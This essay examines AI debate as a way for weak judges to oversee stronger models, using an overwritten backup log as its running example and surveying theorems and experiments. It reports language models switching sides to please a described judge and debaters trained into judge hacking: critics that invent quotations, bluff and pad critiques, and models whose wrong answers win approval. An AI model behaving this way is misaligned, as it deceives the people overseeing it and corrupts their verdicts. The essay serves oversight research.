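Debaters who repeat the judge's prior give a sensible estimate if that prior is accurate, but in Kovařík and Carey's variant with a biased judge, they repeat the bias. In the original story, a debater who answered with the base rate of 0.2 would lose by 0.6 to one who gave the administrator's 0.8. Kovařík and Carey's hardest examples depend on unlucky worlds, but they add that such behaviour "might become the norm with a biased judge."

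Debaters in this model can withhold evidence but never lie about it. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because the judge can check any one feature, which makes lying a mistake for the same reason as in the cat-and-dog game. That reason doesn't apply to the overwritten log.

### The best of nine lies about a digit

In their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues let the liar choose among the nine wrong digits for each image. They played a separate game for each wrong digit and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. The honest player's 88.9% success rate with six pixels therefore means that all nine lies failed on 88.9% of the images.

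In the formula above, the truth would need m = 72 to do so well. The classifier was 59.4% accurate when it saw random pixels and chose among all ten digits, which corresponds to m = 13. Real evidence can apparently outweigh the liar's freedom to choose a falsehood, at least when neither player can alter that evidence.

The liar did much better when it didn't have to declare a digit in advance and could adapt its lie to the pixels already shown. The honest player's success rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Committing early limited the liar's choices, although it could still start with its best lie.

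The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the successful lies in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only pixels with some ink, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The players chose their pixels by searching through possible moves with full access to the judge, and this search found lies the honest player couldn't disprove, even though nobody had told the liar what to look for.

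### Siding with the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models choose a position because the judge is likely to agree with it. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 that all four answered consistently.

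Before each debate, the researchers described the judge to one of the models and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description so that the judge would disagree with that model. A model that put duty ahead of retribution, for example, might have to persuade a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

All four models often abandoned their own view and chose the judge's side when they had a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. Having an opponent made no consistent difference. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where an AI argues without an opponent.

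Yet in these same experiments, as mentioned earlier, models argued more persuasively for what they believed. All four had higher Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess, when they defended their own views. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their author believed, it tended to prefer those that models had written against their own beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant.

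We can't tell from these results whether switching sides would have helped the models win. They chose sides to please the judge described to them, but the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, never played that character, and had leanings of its own. There were also no correct answers, so a model that switched sides was not necessarily choosing a falsehood. But even without debate training for this experiment, the models adjusted their positions to suit the audience when they could choose a side.

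### What happens when models train against a judge

Training can teach a debater to exploit the judge's mistakes, even if it doesn't plan its lies. Researchers call this judge hacking. Several groups studied it in 2026, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers.

The research group Arcadia Alignment nearly reproduced the best-of-nine example in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and scored every solution with a weaker judge. They then calculated the effect of submitting the highest-scoring of several attempts. On programming problems, choosing from up to twenty attempts raised the judge's approval but lowered the proportion of correct solutions.

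On the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Choosing the most plausible attempt can help when some attempts are correct and the judge tends to score them higher. A dishonest debater does not get this benefit because it chooses only among falsehoods.

When a critic argued against each solution, the programming results no longer got worse with more attempts. Using the most damaging critique, rather than an ordinary one, made no clear difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

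Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. One judge was about as perceptive as our administrator with m = 3. Before training, it scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 74% of the time. It accepted 68% of the smallest model's answers to new problems, and 33% of those answers were correct. After 150 training steps, it accepted nearly all of the model's answers, and only 9% were correct.

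A larger judge, which had ranked right answers above wrong ones 88.5% of the time, was much harder to fool. Its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%, while the trained model's accuracy stayed at 33%. The judge may have had little to do with the lack of improvement, since the trained model made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. But accuracy didn't collapse the way it did with the weaker judge.

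Wang gives an example of a wrong answer that the larger judge accepted from another model. The problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The solution correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. Every line looks like part of a good solution, and only someone who repeats the addition will notice the mistake.

More judges may not help if they all find the same falsehoods plausible. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. To keep accuracy low, Zhou used an answer format that discouraged reasoning, and the gap was far smaller when the model could work through each problem. But the wrong answers also fooled models from other developers. A panel of three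 different judges, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for bias. Zhou's panel applied a stricter rule and still let through more than half of the wrong answers.

Zhou reduced the proportion of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2% by requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given. This works because the judge can do the arithmetic. The administrator could also write down an answer before hearing from Alice and Bob, but without the log, that answer would only be the prior.

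Critics can learn to fool judges too. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic came to rely on bluffs, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that its opponent had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. The bluffs often worked, even though the judge had the question and the solution and could have checked the critic's claims. When the other debater could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

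Even the normal judge favored long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. Instructing the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions wasn't enough, because it earned more reward by attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded.

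Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained debaters on the QuALITY reading test, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. But the debaters could quote from the text. Each question also had only two possible answers, and the researchers assigned the sides, so the dishonest debater had to defend the one false answer, and k was 1.

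### When there are no holes to poke

In the exchange about the video game, the sceptic also raised a harder case, in which our physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to introduce an unfamiliar theory, while the liar can argue from the physics the judge learned at school, so the liar wins if the judge stops listening too soon.

Shah replied that the honest debater can start by pointing out flaws in the old theory, then introduce the new one gradually as the inconsistencies accumulate. Similarly, he said, an opponent can attack a simple but false explanation by naming something it fails to explain. This persuaded the sceptic that lies are easier to refute than they had thought, but the sceptic remained less confident than Shah that debate would always reach the most reasonable answer.

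The reply works well for physics. A false theory has consequences almost everywhere, and a judge can compare at least some of them with published measurements. The liar can't choose a version of the theory that avoids all of these comparisons.

The log gives the honest debater much less evidence to use. Suppose Bob falsely claims that it showed a four-second network fault. If the company's router keeps its own records, Alice can point to them. Otherwise she might ask why nothing else on the network failed, and Bob could reply that nothing else was running at that hour. He can also challenge her true account, perhaps by asking why a failing disk worked perfectly the next morning. True accounts often leave some details unexplained, and the administrator can't check which of these objections matter.

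Most falsehoods are probably easier to catch than this one. Suppose each of the nine false causes has an 80% chance of containing a hole that Alice can point out and the administrator can check, and that any such hole loses Bob the debate. If Bob picked a false cause at random, Alice would win 95% of the time. She would find a hole in 80% of debates, and she would win three quarters of the rest because the truth would seem more plausible.

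But Bob knows which false causes have holes, so he names the most plausible one that has none. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the nine has no holes. Averaged over how many such causes there might be, Alice wins about 67% of the time. That is much better than 25%, so Shah's point matters a lot even when only some lies have holes. But researchers who tested the same debate with random falsehoods would find that Alice wins 95% of the time and think the debate much safer than it was.

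Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic improves a judge's verdicts only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than as testimony to summarise. Alice easily meets the first condition because she has read the log, but the administrator can't meet the second, even if they want to verify what she says.

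## What the formal guarantees of debate assume about facts

Several theorems establish when debate leads a weak judge to the right answer. In each, the debate narrows to one small check, and the theorem assumes the judge gets that check right. If the check is about what the overwritten log said, the judge can't look it up, so the theorems, though still true, don't guarantee a right answer.

### How a fast judge can settle slow problems

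Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. H reads the question and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no.

Without any debaters, H can only answer questions that it can work out quickly. If one AI may submit a solution, H can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a very large sudoku. A second AI that replies to the first adds questions of the form "is there a move that works against every reply?" Every further statement adds another layer:

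there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice chooses the statements that follow "there is", and Bob chooses the ones that follow "for every". Alice can win whatever Bob says if the whole formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice says if it is false. When both play perfectly, the winner therefore shows whether the formula is true.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this kind, with a polynomial number of statements and a polynomial-time H, so Irving and colleagues conclude that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. For instance, suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The debaters play a game of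 it, and H only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which could require unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy for what real systems might do. It also lets us choose a different judge program, H, for each problem. The judge's final check is correct because we chose a program that makes it correct, and the question and the statements contain everything that program needs.

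### Sixteen numbers and sixteen nights

The prime-counting debate shows how much depends on the last check. In a small version, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
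| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice had given the true total of six, she could have split it truthfully every time, and Bob would never have reached a false leaf claim. Testing one leaf claim is therefore enough to settle whether her total is correct.

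Suppose the administrator asks how many of the last sixteen backups left a disk error in the log. The logs are gone, but Alice and Bob read them beforehand and know that the answer is six. The administrator thinks each night had an 80% chance of a disk error. The debaters use the same halving procedure, and the administrator decides the leaf claim by choosing the side that seems more likely.

If Alice truthfully answers six, she has to say that ten of the nights had no disk error. Bob steers the debate to one of those nights, and the administrator, who thinks an error was more likely, rules against her. Any other total below sixteen also loses, because it leaves at least one night without an error. But if Alice answers sixteen, she claims an error at every leaf, and the administrator upholds whichever claim Bob picks.

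Sixteen is therefore the only answer that can survive, but the administrator doesn't believe it. At 80% a night, they would expect about thirteen errors, and if the nights are independent, the chance of sixteen is less than 3%. Each halving was valid and the additions were correct, but the procedure counted the nights on which the administrator would guess "disk error".

Losing just one log does less damage to a count. If fifteen logs survive and the missing one showed no disk error, Alice can falsely claim that it did and win with a count of seven, which is one too many. But if the question were whether the number of errors was odd, the same false leaf would change the answer from no, which is correct, to yes.

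### Human judgement as an oracle

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a clause in a contract is fair, so later theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in *How to Avoid Debate*, this has attracted researchers to debate because its PSPACE result still holds when the calculation includes calls to a black box, whereas the classic methods by which a single powerful system can prove its answer to a weak checker no longer work in general.

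*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a task as a set of instructions, M, with access to an oracle, O. The correct answer is whatever M produces when run with O's answers. O stands for human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. If a search could still find a copy of the log, O could provide the log's contents.

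Without a copy, we can interpret O in two ways. If O is a source that always correctly reports what the log showed, the theorem is about the log, but the administrator cannot carry out its last step because they have no such source to ask. If O is the administrator's own answer, they can carry out the last step, but "correct" now means "agrees with the administrator", and if the administrator answers from their prior, the proof is only about that prior.

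This inference from the definitions has an odd consequence for honesty. In the model, both debaters can accurately predict what O would say, and the honest one follows a procedure based on those predictions. If the administrator would answer "disk error", Alice has to write "disk error" to count as honest, even if she read about an expired password.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, with at most one question to the oracle. Bob can win by pointing to a real mistake, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. But if the step is a claim about what was in the log, the judge has to compare Alice's entry with a guess.

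A second version of the protocol allows for raters who disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This test is sensible when the raters can read the study, but if they can't, it measures how well Alice predicts their guesses.

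*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents the prover–estimator protocol, which addresses a different problem, that of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

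In the new protocol, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the last round the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and

Alice's reward = d × (oracle's answer − Bob's estimate)

where d is 1 if Alice said the estimate was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Suppose Bob knows that the log showed no disk error and gives the claim a probability of 5%. Alice says that this is too low, the administrator answers yes, and Alice earns 0.95. Bob would have lost nothing if he had said 100%. Training with this reward would teach him to estimate what the administrator will say.

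Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion depends too delicately on a few of them. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate moves to it. At the end, Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's.

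Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover–estimator debate because it holds for every question instead of on average, and because each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does. But in their model, a leaf claim has no truth value apart from the oracle's answer, which is correct by definition, so the stronger guarantee doesn't help establish what the log contains.

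### When one of twenty-three bits is a guess

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge has to read. It measures this by query complexity, the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs log₂(s) bits to read which gate Bob named. The judge then reads that gate's output and its two inputs, which makes three more:

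bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit with 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) gates, the judge needs to read at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Making the circuit 1,024 times larger adds only ten more. A judge who can trust what they read therefore has much less to read.

Twenty of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. If Bob names a gate at the edge of the circuit, its inputs are part of the original problem, and the judge reads them from there instead of taking Alice's word for them. Suppose one of these inputs should be 1 if last night's log showed a disk error and 0 if it didn't. The administrator can read the other 22 bits but has to guess this one.

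Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss guesses, so what follows is an inference from their protocol. One doubtful bit among 23, or among a million, can decide the verdict, because the debaters choose which gate the judge looks at. A debater who would gain from the bad guess will choose the gate that needs it. If the final answer depends on last night's log and the administrator's guess is right 20% of the time, the verdict is also right 20% of the time.

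The administrator's guess can defeat Alice even when it doesn't affect the final answer. Suppose the circuit calculates whether most of the last thousand nights had disk errors. Only 200 did, so last night can't change the result. Alice correctly answers no and honestly writes down every gate's output, using a 0 for last night. Bob names a gate whose output would be different if that 0 were a 1. The administrator guesses 1, finds that Alice's output for that gate doesn't match and rules against her. To win, she would have had to predict the administrator's guess and run the whole calculation with a disk error that never happened.

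If the answer depends on a bit the judge can't read, a cleverer protocol won't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that when an answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge's decision rule must too. They also prove that letting the judge toss coins saves very little, using an argument much like the one about Alice and Bob's identical tables. They take two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, and construct a transcript in which Alice says what she honestly would for the first input and Bob says what he honestly would for the second. This transcript can occur with either input, so a judge who doesn't read the differing bit will reach the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one.

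### How much error the proofs allow

No real oracle is perfect, and the theorems differ in how much error they allow. The PSPACE theorem and the query-complexity bound both assume the final check is correct. In the query-complexity paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave oracles for human values as an open problem.

Doubly-efficient debate allows small errors in probabilities. It requires that if every oracle probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. An average of many people's replies meets this condition easily, but whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed reply reverses the answer.

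Even with K = 1, the proof only allows for shifts of less than one percentage point. If the log showed no disk error, the administrator's 80% is wrong by 80 points. Asking more people doesn't correct this. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol would have the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question, but answers from administrators who never saw the log could only give a very precise estimate of what administrators tend to guess.

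Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two questions in the doubly-efficient paper that are directly relevant to the log. One is whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. The other is how to distinguish uncertainty due to real randomness from uncertainty due to the judge's ignorance. An oracle that answers yes 80% of the time looks the same in either case.

The two protocols that divide claims into parts require stability, meaning that small errors in the parts must not greatly affect the conclusion. An example adapted from Li and colleagues shows how this helps. Alice claims that 66 of the last 99 nights had disk errors, so most nights did. If most nights didn't, at least 17 of her 66 must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false one.

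Now suppose that ten of the 99 logs are missing and the administrator believes whatever Alice says about those nights. At most ten of her false claims can be about those nights, so the administrator can check at least seven others. Bob's chance of catching her falls to about 11%, but repeating the debate forty times raises it to nearly 99%. If Alice had claimed only 50 nights out of 99, one false claim could have changed the conclusion, and Bob could have objected to her argument without checking any logs.

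Stability therefore protects against a few missing facts, but it doesn't help when all 99 logs are missing, because the administrator then upholds every claim that Bob picks. In the prover–estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better than theirs. They suggest that further progress may require relaxing this assumption, although they doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind a person's judgement. In the log example, reading that code would explain how the administrator arrived at 80%, but it wouldn't reveal what the log had shown.

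Chen and colleagues need only one AI, with no opponent, when a calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. If the result stays the same with 1% of all the answers wrong, their most efficient version needs on the order of a hundred checks. They suggest making human answers more reliable by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote among several people. That would correct slips and misunderstandings, but not a wrong guess shared by most of the people asked.

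Geoffrey Irving's forum post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a way to handle a judge who gives some wrong answers when no one knows which ones are wrong. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of all possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold up with that many wrong answers.

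In our administrator's case, the rule would prevent a plausible falsehood from winning because of its prior probability. Bob would overwrite the answer about the log, which is only one of very many answers. But he could do the same if Alice were telling the truth, so she could never establish that there had been a disk error. A commenter on the post similarly worried that Bob might always be able to overwrite the few answers that mattered.

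Irving also points out that we have to say which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose administrators are right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, and the other 1% are about missing logs. Debaters who have trained for long enough could reduce nearly every dispute to a question about a missing log. We could then infer almost nothing about the verdicts from the judge's ordinary accuracy of 99%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that the mistakes in research done by AI agents would be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

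The same commenter asked how anyone could measure the fraction when nobody knows the true answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some of the answers. That would work for a difficult judgement about evidence that still exists, but a larger team could not recover the log.

### What the 2025 safety-case sketch asks of people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a possible safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They wanted to identify what evidence is still missing, and they don't think the argument would be strong with current techniques.

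The argument depends on four main conditions. Training must teach the agent to play the debate game well, and playing well must mean giving correct answers nearly all the time. Continued training must keep the error rate low while the agent is in use, and the agent must be used only where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues imagine a process far too large to run, in which debaters explore every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge decides every leaf claim. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following a single path. The sketch therefore has to show that debate imitates the full process well and that the full process finds the truth. The second part depends on human judgement. The overwritten log is a problem for the full process itself, since exploring every argument would repeatedly bring the judge back to the same missing fact.

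The judge in the sketch is itself an AI model that simulates human judgement. Buhl and colleagues require separate limits on the systematic error in the human judgements and in the simulation. If people guess "disk error" when the log showed something else, a perfect simulation will repeat their mistake.

They are less concerned about random errors, which they expect to "wash out" during training. If a judge who can see the evidence misreads one debate in ten, an honest debater still wins 90% of the time, so training still favours honesty. The administrator's errors don't wash out, because the administrator sides with Alice every time and each further debate would reward her false claims again.

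To show that people's systematic errors are small enough, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that the results might not carry over to fields without known answers. Researchers would also learn little about missing evidence from good results in mathematics, where nothing is hidden from the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One improvement they suggest is letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge.

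The proposed setting could itself create facts that no one can check. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which makes it harder for the agent to coordinate a plan across several runs. But unless the developers save the records first, a later dispute about what an experiment showed would be just like the dispute about the log. Those records could matter a great deal, because Buhl and colleagues name fake experimental data as one form of sabotage that the safety case has to rule out.

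### When an AI reports what a person would believe

A similar problem can arise with a single AI and no debate. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have detected the theft, but the person still sees a diamond. The goal is for the AI to tell the person that the diamond is gone.

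If we train an AI on questions that people can already answer and reward it for correct answers, we can't tell whether it has learned to report what it knows or to work out what a person would believe and report that. Both habits earn the same reward because they produce the same answers whenever the person is right, and they differ when the person is mistaken, as with the picture in the vault.

Debate can also reward debaters for predicting someone else's answer. In feature debate, if nothing the debaters can reveal would change the judge's prior, both give that prior as their answer. In the oracle models, even the honest debater has to predict what the oracle will say.

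An opponent could help with the vault, perhaps by telling the person to look for the edge of the picture. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered debate as one of several ways AI systems might help people understand more, but they doubted that such help would always be enough. In training, an AI can learn ways of predicting the world that nobody can turn into an argument a person could follow. A person with the best possible help would then still be wrong about some things, and an AI that had learned to predict that person's conclusions would still get full marks. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible way for debate to fail was enough reason to keep looking, and they did not need to claim that debate usually fails.

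The dispute about the log is simpler in one respect. The administrator knows what a disk error is, and Alice can describe what she read in a single sentence. A better explanation wouldn't help, because the administrator doesn't know whether to believe her. A reliable way to read what an AI knows could settle the dispute, if Alice or Bob still remembers what the log said.

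## Evidence that can settle the dispute

The administrator can't tell from the arguments alone whether Alice or Bob is right about the overwritten log, because the liar can say anything an honest debater could. The administrator needs evidence that the liar can't produce or can't explain away, such as a genuine copy of the log, a trace that the failure left somewhere else, or a contradiction in one debater's story.

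### A copy that nobody can forge

Suppose the backup software digitally signs each log, so the administrator can tell a genuine copy from a fake. Suppose also that Alice saved a copy before newer entries overwrote the original. She can then show the administrator a signed line reporting a disk error only if the log contained one. Because Alice has an option in one state that she lacks in the other, the two tables of plans are no longer identical. An administrator who sides with Alice only when she produces the line will be right every time, whatever their prior.

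What Alice leaves out is also evidence. An honest Alice who had the line would show it, because it would win her the debate. If she talks about the age of the disks instead, the administrator can conclude that the line doesn't exist.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied situations like this, where the parties send messages that the listener can verify. One of the main results, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. A debate between two opposed sides meets that condition, since Alice wants a disk error known and Bob wants its absence known. With the overwritten log, the truth stays hidden only because neither of them can send a message that the administrator can verify.

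A judge can learn from a debater's silence even when there is no opponent. For example, Alice might be alone with a signed log and want the administrator to think it shows as many disk errors as possible. The true number is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to five. If she always kept quiet, the administrator would estimate 2.5 errors, so she would do better to show any log with three or more. Silence would then mean zero, one or two errors, an average of one, so she should also show a log with two. That would lower the average for silence to half an error, so she should show a log with one as well. She has no reason to show a log with none, so the administrator can conclude from her silence that there were no errors.

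All of this assumes the administrator knows that Alice has a copy. Let q be the probability that she does. If the log showed a disk error, Alice stays silent only when she has no copy, which has probability 1 − q. If the log showed no disk error, she is certain to stay silent. Her silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 − q. With the administrator's original prior of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the results are:

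| Chance that Alice has a signed copy | Likelihood ratio of her silence | Probability of a disk error after her silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0% | 1 | 80% |

The bottom row describes the original story, in which Alice has no copy. She would have nothing to show even if she were honest, so it would be a mistake to hold this against her.

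Alice can answer any suspicion about her silence by saying that she never saved a copy, which the administrator may also be unable to check. A company could avoid this problem by having its software save a signed copy of everything its agents read. The administrator would then know that q is close to 100%, and would rarely have to look at the copies, because a debater who knew about them would have little to gain by lying.

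Bob might have a copy too. If he and Alice are equally likely to have one and neither produces it, the administrator's odds don't change, because the missing evidence counts equally against each side. If each has a copy half the time, whichever debater is right can prove it in half of the debates, and the administrator decides the rest from the prior. When the administrator's prior for a disk error is 80% but the log shows one in only 20% of cases, these copies raise accuracy from 20% to 60%.

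### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Researchers have tested disclosure mostly with QuALITY, the reading test that asks difficult questions about long stories. The first attempts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three short excerpts as support. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded of a wrong one. The judges, 194 online workers, could also look through the story for only 90 seconds.

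Judges who saw only the story were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well didn't help, with accuracy between 68% and 72%. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments.

The people writing the arguments hadn't been able to answer each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave the judges five minutes for each decision. Judges with the story and excerpts chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

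One of their questions shows how a genuine excerpt can fail to settle a dispute. The question is what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer says that this is just what bounty hunters would want. The honest writer correctly replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no short excerpt can prove this, because a judge may need the whole text to confirm that something is absent.

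In these two studies, the judges could read some of the story for themselves. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow so that the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

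The comparison was consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is realistic, since a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

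Judges also needed less evidence in debates. By the end, they had seen an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent doesn't refute it, so the debater doesn't have to prove it. The administrator made the same inference from Alice's silence. The inference works here because the opponent could have quoted the story.

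The results were different when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and often failed to address its opponent's points. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. A program compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judges were people or AI models.

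| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People with five minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
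| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

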